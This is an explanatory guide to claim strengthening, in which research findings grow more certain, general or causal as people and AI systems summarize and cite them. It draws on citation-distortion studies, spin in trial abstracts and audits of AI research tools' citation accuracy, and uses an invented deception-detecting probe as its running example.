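# Claim Strengthening When AI Systems Summarize and Cite Research

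## What claim strengthening is and how to recognize it

Claim strengthening happens when a research claim comes to sound more certain, more general or more causal as people or AI systems pass it on, without new evidence to justify the change. Researchers have documented it for decades in citations, abstracts, press releases and news written by people, and since 2025 they have also measured it in text written by AI systems. It matters most to people who run or rely on a pipeline, a sequence of steps in which each AI system works from text that earlier ones produced, because a qualification can be lost at every step.

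The following example is invented. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to flag answers in which the model deceives its user. In two small models the probe catches 71% of the deceptive answers on one benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). The researchers write that this "suggests such probes may help monitoring". Three AI systems then summarize in turn, each working only from the text before it:

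1. "A probe caught 71% of deceptive answers in two small models, which suggests that probes can help monitoring."
2. "Recent work shows that probes catch most deceptive answers in language models."
3. "Probes detect deception in language models."

Nobody in this chain lied, and nobody ran another experiment.

### The terms

A claim is a statement that evidence could support or undermine. The researchers made two claims: a result (the probe caught 71%) and an inference from it (probes may help monitoring). The third summary makes one claim, which matches neither. It covers the same subject as the result, but more broadly. The researchers were that broad only in the inference, which they hedged with "may."

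A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as tentative, like "suggests" and "may" in the original. A booster marks a claim as certain. "Shows" in the second summary is a mild booster, and "proves" and "clearly" are stronger. Hyland (1998), in *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, studied both in 56 research papers from eight disciplines and found that their use varies widely by discipline. An unhedged sentence may therefore be normal in a mathematics journal, so recognizing claim strengthening requires comparing the summary with its source.

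Hedges and boosters both affect expressed certainty, meaning how sure the wording makes a claim sound. Counting hedges is a poor way to measure it. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) compared hedge counts with trained annotators' ratings of how certain scientific findings sounded, and found only a moderate correlation (r = 0.55). One of the paper's examples is a sentence stating that further research is necessary to understand whether a relationship is causal, which is plainly uncertain but contains no hedge from the paper's word list.

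Scope is the range of people, models, tasks or conditions that a claim covers. The original claim covers two small models and one benchmark, while the third summary covers language models in general. The summary uses a generic, which is an unquantified statement about a whole category. "Probes detect deception", for example, could mean some probes, most probes or all of them. Generics are common. UC Santa Cruz (2019) reported that an analysis of nearly 1,150 psychology articles found generic language in 89% of the research summaries. Maureen Callanan, a developmental psychologist who co-wrote the analysis, contrasted reporting how the children in a particular study behaved with announcing "what 5-year-olds do".

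Readers take generics more broadly than past-tense or hedged conclusions. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, each written as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge, depending on the survey version. Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions 0.30 lower. Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower, while ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.25 and 0.53 points higher than laypeople did. So a scientist can mean a generic modestly and have an AI system treat it as sweeping. Switching to the past tense may not be much protection, because the paper's published version adds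 that laypeople also read past-tense conclusions more broadly than the experts did.

The root source of a claim is the study or experiment that first produced the evidence for it. Here, it is the test on two small models. The three summaries all describe that test, so a reader who cites all three still has one root source.

### Wording, support and acceptance

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) follows Hyland's later work in distinguishing three kinds of certainty. Linguistic, or expressed, certainty is how strongly a publication states a claim. Epistemic certainty is how far the evidence supports the claim. Social certainty is how far other researchers accept it.

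In the probe example, the support is one benchmark and two models throughout, but the expressed certainty increases at each step. Acceptance is harder to see from inside the chain, but if ten later briefings copy the third summary, a newcomer will reasonably assume that the field has settled the matter.

A strengthened claim may still be true. Perhaps probes do detect deception in language models generally, and somebody will demonstrate it next year. It is still a mistake to word the claim more strongly than the evidence available at the time supports.

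Claim strengthening differs from fabrication, which adds something that no source contains, such as a benchmark nobody ran or a catch rate of 91%. A fact-checker who opens the source has a good chance of finding a fabrication. Strengthening is harder to catch this way because the source exists, deals with probes and deception, and does report a success. Thelwall suggests thinking of it as a "weak hallucination", in which an AI system states no false fact but misrepresents the strength of the evidence.

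A model is miscalibrated when its confidence in its own answers does not match how often they turn out to be right. Detecting this requires many answers and a key, whereas strengthening can be detected by comparing a source with its rewrite. For this reason, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates expressed certainty from both calibration and factual truth. It measures how often a rewrite changes expressed certainty in either direction, which it calls certainty distortion. In one of its cases, a radiology report gives chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one of several possible explanations for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, and the model Qwen3 (8B) attributes the space to the disease in its paraphrase. The model's calibration on medical questions would not reveal this change, because the report it was paraphrasing already contained the correct, hedged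 claim.

Unlike fraud, claim strengthening doesn't require intent to deceive. A researcher who made up the 71% would commit fraud even if every later summary reproduced the figure and its hedges faithfully. Strengthening can happen without anyone being dishonest, and in an AI pipeline there may be no person at the step where it happens. Someone could strengthen a claim on purpose, but the text would show the same signs, so the procedure below doesn't consider motive.

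### Marking a claim before and after a step

To check a step for claim strengthening, a reader can compare the text that went into it with the text that came out. The reader writes out each claim in both texts as a separate sentence, pairs the claims that concern the same finding, and compares each pair on five dimensions. For each dimension, the reader notes whether the claim became stronger, became weaker or stayed the same, and copies down the words that decided it. The table shows this comparison for the whole invented chain, from the researchers' text to the third summary.

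| Dimension | What to compare | Researchers' text | Third summary | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Hedges, boosters, reporting verbs | "suggests", "may" | None | Stronger |
| Scope | Which people, models or tasks | Two small models | "language models" | Stronger |
| Causal force | Co-occurrence, effect or general capacity | A probe "caught" labeled answers | Probes "detect deception" | Stronger, arguably |
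| Conditions and numbers | Quantities, test settings, if-clauses | 71%, one benchmark | None | Lost |
| Attribution | Who found it, and in which study | The researchers' own study | None | Lost |

The third row is the debatable one. The researchers observed that the probe's output correlated with answers that the benchmark labels as deceptive. "Detect deception" implies that the probe responds to deception itself, when it might respond to something that accompanies deception in those test questions, such as a certain answer length. A second marker could fairly leave that row unchanged. The fourth row omits the 71%, so a reader can no longer work out that the probe missed 29% of the deceptive answers, and will not think to ask how many honest answers it flagged by mistake.

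Marking each step separately also shows where the distortion happened. The first summary changed "may" to "can" and dropped the benchmark, which is a small loss. Most of the distortion came from the second, which introduced "shows", generalized from two small models to language models, replaced 71% with "most" and reduced the attribution to "recent work". The third step removed little because most of the detail was already gone.

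The dimensions draw on two schemes that researchers have tried on real text. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired findings from papers with news reports and tweets about them and marked causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. Pei and Jurgens split certainty into six aspects, including numbers, extent, probability and conditions. They found that uncertainty about whether something happens, or about what people should do, makes a whole sentence sound much less certain, while uncertainty about a number barely changes how certain it sounds. This is a reason to give numbers their own row, since someone judging only a sentence's overall impression could easily miss the loss of a number.

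Another reason to keep the rows separate is that a claim can be strengthened in one way and weakened in another. In an example from Wührl and colleagues, a paper describes a correlation between fathers talking about weight and adolescents dieting or using unhealthy weight control. A report of the finding changes fathers to parents and adolescents to kids, and says these conversations "could" cause eating disorders. The report broadens the scope and turns the correlation into a causal claim, but it also expresses less certainty. A single overall score might be near zero even though the claim is badly distorted.

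Two careful people will often mark the same pair differently. Wührl and colleagues' annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in the relevant field or a related one, but their agreement beyond chance was only about 0.2 for causality and for generality, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a pilot, annotators judged all the dimensions together and agreement was very low, so the team split the work into separate tasks. It seems wise to do the same and go through a document once per dimension. Training probably also helps. Pei and Jurgens gave their annotators an hour of instruction and several rounds of practice and discussion, and agreement reached 0.67 for overall certainty, though on a different statistic and a different task. For important claims, two people should mark the pair independently and then discuss any differences by referring to the copied words.

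### When a stronger wording is warranted

Claims should sometimes get stronger, because researchers can drop early hedges as they learn more. The test is whether new evidence appeared between the weaker version and the stronger one.

Suppose that, after the second summary, another group had tried such probes on twelve larger models and four more benchmarks and caught similar shares of deceptive answers. A writer who knew of this could drop "small", widen the scope to the models tested and cite both studies. New evidence justifies changing only the parts of a claim it bears on. Results from more models justify a wider scope, but they do not justify deleting the catch rate, and they leave open whether the probe responds to deception or to something that accompanies it. Further summaries of the original study and additional papers citing it are not new evidence. (When a claim comes to seem more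 authoritative through citation alone, this is called citation amplification.) A reanalysis of the original data is a harder case, but it probably counts because, unlike a more confident rereading of the abstract, it adds information about the evidence.

A summary can shorten a claim without strengthening it, as long as the remaining words imply no more than the source supports. For example, "In two small models, a probe caught most deceptive answers on one benchmark" omits the exact figure but doesn't overstate the result.

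The classic description of how claims harden comes from two sociologists. Latour and Woolgar (1979), in *Laboratory Life*, drew on two years that Latour spent observing a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. They sorted the statements in its papers and conversations into five types, according to how much qualification surrounds the basic assertion. The probe claim can take all five forms:

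- Type 1, a conjecture: "Probes might one day detect deception."
- Type 2, a claim with a remark on the state of the evidence: "There is some evidence that probes detect deception, though so far only from small models."
- Type 3, an assertion inside a lighter qualifier, often just a reference: "Probes were reported to detect deception (reference)."
- Type 4, the bare assertion, as in a textbook: "Probes detect deception."
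- Type 5, an assumption so familiar that nobody states it, as when a monitoring plan includes a probe and gives no reason.

Latour and Woolgar portray the laboratory's work as a struggle to move its own claims down this list by persuading colleagues to drop the qualifiers. Colleagues push back, and a referee who calls a claim "premature" can return it to type 1. Fahnestock (1986), in *Accommodating Science*, proposed using the same scale to describe how claims change between scientific papers and popular accounts. Type 5 is the hardest for someone auditing a pipeline to catch, because the claim no longer has a sentence of its own and a search of the text for lost hedges will not find it.

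The scale describes a statement's wording, which does not settle how factual the statement is. Latour and Woolgar point out that adding a reference to a bare assertion can weaken or strengthen it, depending on the context. The reference can weaken the assertion by reminding readers that particular people made the claim on a particular occasion, or strengthen it by giving it support.

Their material also shows why the test has to take evidence into account. They traced citations of one of the laboratory's papers, which concluded that a synthetic substance inhibits growth hormone in rats. Between 1974 and 1977 it received 62 citations from 53 papers. Of these, 31 used the conclusion as a fact in an introduction. Four papers confirmed it with new data, and one raised doubts about an assay. Whether any of the 31 was justified in stating the conclusion as fact depends on the evidence that could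 be cited for it at the time, which can't be determined from the wording alone.

Across biomedicine as a whole, sentences that cite a paper also tend to contain fewer hedges when the paper is older or more cited. In *Citations and certainty*, Small, Boyack and Klavans (2019) took about a million papers that other articles had cited in at least ten sentences, and measured the share of citing sentences that contained "may", "could" or "might". For papers that report findings rather than methods, the share fell from almost 9% among the least cited to 5% among the most cited. For method papers, it fell from 5.5% to 1%. The share also fell as non-method papers aged, from 9.5% in the year of publication to 6.9% twenty years later, with the steepest fall in the first five years.

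Small and colleagues interpret this as a sign that citation counts reflect how certain scientists consider a result. They may well be right, since findings that survive further tests would attract more citations and need fewer hedges. But a finding that authors copy from one introduction to the next, without anyone testing it again, could show the same pattern, and counting three words cannot distinguish the two cases. The measure is also rough, because it assumes that a hedge in a citing sentence applies to the cited work. For one paper in the study, on classifying human cancers by their microRNA (short RNA molecules that regulate genes), the hedging rate rose from 5% to 15% between the paper's fourth and tenth years. Small and colleagues attribute the rise to new questions about its clinical use, but the hedged sentences they print as examples concern the resistance of cancer stem cells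 to treatment, which is a different claim.

Even among the least cited papers, about nine in ten citing sentences contained none of the three words. Citations in this literature are normally unhedged, so a reader, or an AI system that learns from such text, can infer very little from an unhedged citation about how well anyone has tested the result.

### Weakening is an error too

A reader who distrusts strong wording may overcorrect and ask for hedges everywhere. If the third summary had read "some researchers think probes might be of some use against deception", it would have left out a measured result. Human writers do make this mistake. Wührl and colleagues found that 15% of the findings that papers stated with certainty were presented as uncertain in news and tweets, while 13% changed in the opposite direction. Pei and Jurgens compared 6,586 findings in abstracts with news descriptions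 of them and found that the descriptions sounded less certain on average.

Cautious claims about what AI systems can do can also mislead. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, collected cases in which researchers made the best language systems of the time look less capable than they were. The main example is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added distracting sentences to a reading test. The best system they examined fell from a score of 81 to 39 on the harder of their two altered versions. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on that version, but papers kept citing the 2017 result without naming the systems it came from. One award-winning paper used it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems".

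Judged on the five dimensions, that is a strengthened claim. It widens the scope from some systems of 2017 to deep learning in general and drops the conditions. It seems modest only because the finding is negative. The probe study could be misreported in the same way. "The probe missed 29% of deceptive answers in two small models" is a fair report, but "probes fail to catch deception" has the same fault as the third summary. A marker should therefore treat a negative finding the same way as a positive one.

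Bowman thinks that such errors do practical harm. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who insist that it cannot work, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased. Underclaiming also leaves people unprepared for what more capable systems will do. Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure on a test should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the test's designers set out to trick that model or one like it. Bowman proposes no matching rule for successes, because researchers tend to check those again on each new generation of models. They rarely recheck failures, so people can keep citing an old failure long after the systems that produced it have gone out of use.

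## Tracing a claim through the papers that cite it

Comparing a source with its rewrite is enough when there are only two texts, but a published claim has often passed through several. For example, a paper may cite a review that cites two older papers, one of which cites another review. Someone who checks only the nearest citation may find that it matches the claim exactly and still be several citations away from any evidence.

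### How a belief about a muscle disease spread

Probably the best-known example concerns inclusion body myositis, a disease that gradually weakens muscles. Many researchers came to believe that patients' muscle fibers produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibers. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) investigated how this belief spread, not whether it was true.

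Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, searched PubMed, an index of medical literature, for English-language papers that might discuss beta amyloid or its precursors in connection with muscle disease. The search returned 766 papers, 242 of which discussed these molecules in inclusion body myositis. Greenberg copied out every statement about the belief and the citations supporting each one, then sorted the papers into those with data on the question, reviews, experiments on animals or cell cultures, and everything else. This produced a network with papers as points and citations as arrows. Of its 675 citations, 636 supported the belief, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with data.

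Ten of the papers reported data that clearly bore on the belief. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably described mostly the same data without citing each other. Six weakened or refuted it. Three of these six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the others, though a typical biopsy contains thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

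Greenberg calls this pattern citation bias, which means systematically ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. Rivalry between laboratories does not seem to explain it, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four popular ones. One of those two reported that invading immune cells produce beta amyloid in all inflammatory muscle diseases, which suggests another source for the protein. Its authors never cited that finding again, although they made 104 citations about beta amyloid to other papers with data.

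Amplification is the growth of a belief through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold, while the number of supportive citation paths (chains leading from one paper to the next) rose 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical papers had 28 paths. A single review lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%. One new citation to a well-connected review adds many paths at once, so the path count is easy to over-interpret. The concentration of paths is more informative because it means that almost everyone who followed the citations back to data would have passed through the same few reviews.

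Invention means creating a "fact" through citation. In 27 papers, researchers wrote that beta amyloid builds up before other abnormalities appear, presenting this as a hypothesis in some papers and as fact in others. In 2006, two researchers stated it as fact and cited a paper that included only the suggestion that the deposits "may represent early changes". Greenberg calls this citation transmutation, and it is a clear example of claim strengthening. Nine of the 37 citations supporting the idea were dead ends, meaning that the cited paper contained nothing about timing.

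Another form of invention is citation diversion, in which an author cites a real finding but changes its meaning. One team found no beta amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and found it in only a "few fibers" in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirmation. Some authors also listed conference abstracts as if they were full papers, so claims entered the literature without anyone having reviewed the methods behind them.

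Grant proposals showed the same patterns. Greenberg asked for 27 proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, apparently the most relevant. Eight contained citation bias or invention. The nine proposals cited data on the belief 23 times: 20 citations were to supportive papers, one was to critical content, and two presented a critical paper as supportive. One applicant called the buildup "an early event", "justifying our focused investigation", and cited two papers. One of these papers offered the idea only as a hypothesis, and the other called it likely based on that hypothesis.

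Citation bias needs a different check from the rest because it can make a claim look stronger than the whole body of evidence allows, even when every sentence is faithful to its source. By contrast, a reader can catch transmutation by comparing two sentences, as in the five-dimension table above.

Greenberg also simulated the network without the bias, by adding citations to comparable critical papers wherever authors had made a supportive claim. Five of the six neglected papers then became "authorities" under an algorithm like those search engines use to rank web pages. Greenberg concluded that, without the bias, belief would have been balanced. The simulation can't establish that, because the algorithm counts links, while a reader might have good reasons to trust one experiment more than another.

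The study covers one claim in one field, so it cannot show how common such distortions are. Greenberg was also a party to the dispute. He researched the same disease, doubted the amyloid theory, and decided which data counted as critical. However, the supplement includes the exact wording of every statement, so anyone who disagrees with a label can change it and redo the analysis.

### How often citations misreport their sources

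Soon after Greenberg's study appeared, Kent Anderson described it on The Scholarly Kitchen, the academic publishing blog he founded. His account was sympathetic but made two errors in a few paragraphs. He wrote that the belief concerned the muscles of Alzheimer's patients, which is the wrong disease, and that 94% of citations went to the four supportive papers, which is true only of citations to papers with data.

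Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which researchers had checked about 32,000 citations against their sources. A "quotation error" means that the source does not support the claim, even if the claim doesn't quote the source directly. The combined error rate was 16.9% (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half were major errors, such as a statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome (a memory disorder) citing sources that never mentioned the syndrome. Minor errors were mistakes such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Another 5.3% of citations pointed to a paper that was itself only citing the finding, and many of the studies counted these as errors too.

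The rate has not improved since the 1980s. It varies so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%, so 16.9% is a poor guess for any particular journal or subject. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) gives a higher figure, 25.4%. Some studies had counted references rather than individual citations. When the researchers adjusted for this, the older studies gave 17.0%, so the difference does not mean that authors became more careful.

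These rates cover errors of every kind, including strengthening. A small 2001 study looked specifically at hedges. A medical editor trained in entomology compared five hedged conclusions from ecology papers of 1980 and 1981 with ten later citations of each. The citing authors kept a hedge in 32 of the 50 cases and dropped it in 18. In one original paper, the experiment "suggests" that branches abort more fruit after larvae eat their leaves, but a later author citing it wrote that herbivores "can increase the rate of fruit abortion".

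Some of those 18 changes may have been warranted, because evidence could have accumulated in the meantime. But authors did not drop hedges more often as the years passed. In 1989, two authors with the same literature available described one of the conclusions, one with "may" and the other with no hedge. Fifty citations are too few to be conclusive. The true loss of hedges is probably larger, because the editor left out papers whose own abstracts had already dropped the hedge and counted a hedge as kept even if it was weaker than the original.

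Software can compare far more sentences, though less precisely. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) started from about 42 million full-text papers in many fields. One trained model picked out sentences that report background from a single source, and another picked out results and conclusions in the cited paper. A third scored how closely each citing sentence matched those results and conclusions, from 1 (different claims) to 5 (identical claims). Authors rarely indicate which sentence of a paper they mean, so the team kept the best match for each citing sentence. This gave 13 million pairs, most scoring around 3.5.

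Scores were higher when authors cited their own work, their own field, recent papers or papers that are free to read. This may be because people report a source better when they know it well or have actually opened it, although these are correlations.

The team also looked for errors inherited from intermediate papers, which it calls the "telephone effect". It assembled about 50,000 pairs of papers, matched by year and field, that cite the same claim from the same original. In each pair, one paper cites only the original, while the other also cites an intermediate paper that had cited the original. Papers that also cited an intermediate scored 0.06 points lower on average, and they tended to score lower when the intermediate's own score was low.

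On a five-point scale, 0.06 is a very small difference. Citing the intermediate paper also doesn't prove that its wording influenced anyone, and a claim that is hard to paraphrase would lower both papers' scores even if neither influenced the other. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a low score is not the same as a miscitation. It could come from a stronger claim, a weaker one or a change of emphasis. The study makes inherited error plausible across science as a whole, but gives little indication of how much of it there is.

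Even when the average distortion is small, a single case can do great harm. Chen and colleagues describe a short letter from 1980 on opioid use among hospital inpatients. By 2017 it had more than 600 citations, and fewer than 20% of the citing publications mentioned the hospital setting. Many authors broadened the letter's scope without new evidence, citing it to show that opioid prescriptions were safe in general. The resulting impression of low addiction risk played a role in the opioid epidemic.

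### How accurately AI research tools cite

AI research tools now read and cite papers for people. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked the citations in the reports they wrote. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, so a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

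More searching made this worse. When the researchers raised the limit on a model's tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest the models lose track of which source said what as sources pile up. Their scoring may exaggerate the problem, though, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the model may not have meant the source to support all of them. Both models are also older than those now on sale.

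Citation accuracy figures from different audits are hard to compare. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, from a benchmark published in 2025. Audits differ in their tasks, models, and checkers. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that automated checkers disagree about whether a passage supports a claim, so the measured error rate depends on which checker a study uses. Anyone comparing two tools should run the same checker on both and have a person review a sample.

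People who run a pipeline may find it more useful to know where the errors enter. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source systems in which several AI agents search, take notes and write a cited report. In the best system, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation, compared with 28.5% and 7.1% in the other two. The researchers then checked each agent's output against its input. Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the samples. In the best system, the agent that combined several documents into notes made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences.

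Even so, 84.7% of the errors in that system's final reports began with the agent that wrote the report. Most of these were missing or incomplete citations rather than unsupported content. The study labels a sentence a hallucination even when the input supports part of it, so that category would include strengthened claims as well as fabrications. Giving the writing agent short extracts from the documents instead of notes raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to 69.7%, and telling it not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. Both gains are uncertain because the standard errors are three to four percentage points.

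Reviewing a scientific literature is harder than answering a web query. The most informative test of this task is *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), which used 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Experts had already read and classified all of them. Three tools (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM) received the articles and built databases with a supporting quotation for each article. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code was exact, as were 94 of NotebookLM's 101.

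The tools did less well at judging what the quotations meant. Of the 84 articles that mention the plume only in passing, Claude Code classified 40% as substantial discussions of it, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. Two experts found the tools' syntheses of the literature largely accurate, but all three made stronger claims about where researchers agree than the articles justified. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", although the prompt forbade calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated one.

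One synthesis also described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as do several of the articles. The original 1968 definition describes it as warm, *dry* air above a moist layer. The tool had picked up an error that human authors had repeated, and checking its text against those later articles would have seemed to confirm it.

AI tools can also overstate what a paper covers. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), researchers altered the questions that published papers had answered and asked models whether earlier work already covered the new versions. Even when several core parts differed, the models called the original paper a near match 48% of the time, compared with 6% for other papers that differed as much. When they asked the same models to check the papers separately, the models recognized most of these overstatements.

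### A procedure for tracing a claim

Greenberg's method takes a lot of reading, so it makes sense to use it only for the few claims that a decision depends on. It has five steps.

1. **Collect the papers that state the claim.** Search by subject as well as by citation, as Greenberg did, because a paper that nobody cites will appear only in a subject search. AI tools can help if they have access. Al Kalbani and colleagues found that Codex located 42 of the 102 articles on its own and 82 after a researcher logged in to a university library, while Claude Code went from 15 to 79.
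2. **Follow each citation to its root source.** Stop only at a paper that reports its own data on the claim. Baethge and Jergas advise authors to read the paper itself instead of relying on its abstract or on a review. Repeated mistakes are a useful clue that someone skipped this step. In a 1983 study that Chen and colleagues describe, 23% of the papers citing a well-known sociology work repeated the same error in its title.
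3. **Label each citation by what it leads to:** data, a review or a bare assertion. Use a separate label for dead ends. Where more detail matters, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends also separating observations from causal interpretations and hypotheses, and marking which conclusions came from the AI system that wrote the review.
4. **Compare the wording at each citation** on the five dimensions, and note where the claim first became stronger. An AI system can do a first pass, preferably on one citation at a time with the full source in front of it, since models do better with single documents and separate checks.
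5. **Look for contrary results that nobody cites.** Following citations backward will never reach them. Search forward instead, through everything that cites the root source, and look at what else the same authors have published. Two of the six papers that Greenberg found neglected would have turned up that way.

A pipeline that keeps a machine-readable record of its sources can do much of steps 2 and 3 automatically.

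The invented deception probe can serve as an example. Suppose a company's monitoring plan contains the sentence "Probes detect deception in language models, so we will use one." The plan is document H in the table, which lists eight documents in order of publication.

| Document | Type | What it contains | Cites for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Data | A probe caught 71% of deceptive answers in two small models, which "suggests such probes may help monitoring" | None |
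| B | Data | In one larger model, a probe flagged honest answers as often as deceptive ones | A, critically |
| C | Review | "Probes catch most deceptive answers in language models" | A |
| D | Assertion | "Probes detect deception" | C |
| E | Data on another question | Probes can flag factual mistakes; nothing on deception | None |
| F | Assertion | "Probes detect deception" | C, E |
| G | Review | "It is well established that probes detect deception" | C, D |
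| H | Assertion | "Probes detect deception in language models, so we will use one" | D, F, G |

The plan's three citations all agree with it, but they all rest on one study, A. D, F and G contain no data. Of the network's nine supportive citations, four lead to reviews, three lead to bare assertions, and one, from F to E, is a dead end. Only C's citation of A leads to data on deception.

All four routes from H back to A pass through C, much as most paths in Greenberg's network passed through a few reviews, so C is the first place to compare wording. C omits the two small models and the 71%, just as the second summary did in the earlier example. D and F then strengthen the claim further by using "detect", and G adds "well established" without adding any evidence.

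None of this reading would lead to B, because no later document cites it. A search for papers that cite A finds B immediately. If B had not cited A, only a subject search would have worked. B needs the same scrutiny as A, since a badly trained probe would also fail to separate honest answers from deceptive ones. But unless B has such a flaw, the sentence in the plan should change to something like, "In two small models a probe caught 71% of deceptive answers on one benchmark, but in a larger model a probe flagged honest answers just as often as deceptive ones."

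## Checking the steps from results to abstract, press release and news

Following citations back leads to a paper with data, but the claim may already have changed inside that paper. Researchers usually state their main result in the results section, the discussion, the conclusion and the abstract. Their university may then restate it in a press release, and journalists may restate it again. Many readers see only the later versions, and those may be all an AI system can access.

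### From results to abstract

Thelwall used a language model to compare how strongly researchers state the same result in different parts of a paper. The papers came from eight journals published by MDPI, on subjects from agronomy to the humanities. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, identified each article's main result from the full text and scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. About 14,000 articles received all three scores.

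In six of the eight journals, the discussion had the lowest average score, and either the abstract or the conclusion had the highest. In the other two, the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. The discussion is usually where authors consider what else could explain their result, so comparing the abstract with it is a better check than comparing the abstract with the conclusion, since both of those may make stronger claims than the discussion.

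Paywalls and copyright often leave AI systems with only a paper's abstract. If the abstract makes a stronger claim than the discussion section, even an accurate summary of it will overstate the paper's conclusions, and comparing the summary with the abstract won't reveal the problem. Anyone running a pipeline should record, for each paper, whether the system read the full text or just the abstract.

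Thelwall did not test whether AI systems write more confidently when they have only abstracts. The study used a single model and no human raters, on the grounds that what matters is how a model interprets the claims. That is fair, but we still don't know whether an expert would consider these abstracts overstated. The model also scored all three sections in one answer after reading the whole article, whereas a system with only the abstract would have no discussion section to compare it with.

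Medical researchers have used human judges to check the same step. A randomized trial normally has one primary outcome, the measurement chosen in advance to decide whether the treatment worked. A difference between the groups on that outcome is "statistically nonsignificant" if it is small enough to be plausibly due to chance. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron and colleagues (2010) looked for "spin" in reports of trials with this result. They defined spin as reporting that, whatever the motive, presents the treatment as beneficial despite the nonsignificant result or distracts readers from that result.

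Of 616 trial reports published in December 2006, 72 had a clearly identified, nonsignificant primary outcome. Two readers assessed each of the 72 and found spin in 58% of the abstracts' conclusions, compared with 43% of the discussions and 29% of the results sections in the main text. In 17 of the abstracts, the conclusion dealt only with how effective the treatment was. The ranking of sections is less certain than the finding that spin was common, because with so few reports the confidence intervals for abstract conclusions (46% to 70%) and discussions (31% to 55%) overlap.

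Reading the full paper does not always help a reader avoid spin. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 trials and reports spin in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts. Part of that gap may arise because spin could appear in three sections of the main text but only two of the abstract. The rate also varies a good deal by field. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* reports spin in 40 of 51 abstracts, while *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* reports it in 25 of 71 trials. The most common form in the myeloma trials was optimistic wording, such as calling a nonsignificant difference a "trend toward improvement", followed by emphasis on a secondary outcome that had turned out better.

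Optimistic wording is claim strengthening in the ordinary sense. Emphasis on a secondary outcome is harder to catch because the abstract may describe that outcome accurately, so comparing each sentence with the paper won't reveal the problem. A checker has to find the outcome that the researchers chose in advance, then see whether the abstract reports it. If the researchers in the deception probe example had planned to judge the probe on a second benchmark, and it had failed there, an abstract that mentioned only the 71% would be accurate but misleading.

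Spin also influences expert readers. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, Boutron and colleagues later randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read a cancer trial's abstract with or without spin. The clinicians had written, run or reviewed trials, and every abstract came from a trial with a nonsignificant primary outcome. Those who read the version with spin rated the treatment as more beneficial.

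### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

The best evidence on abstracts in AI research comes from word counts in *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026). *SciZoom* covers 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025, divided at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It counts ten hedging words, including "may", "could" and "suggest", and seven assertive ones, including "show" and "prove". Hedges fell 23%, from 1.88 per 1,000 words before the release to 1.45 after it, while assertive words barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25. Hedges fell 31% at one large conference, NeurIPS, and 21% at another, ICLR, so a change in the mix of conferences does not fully explain the drop.

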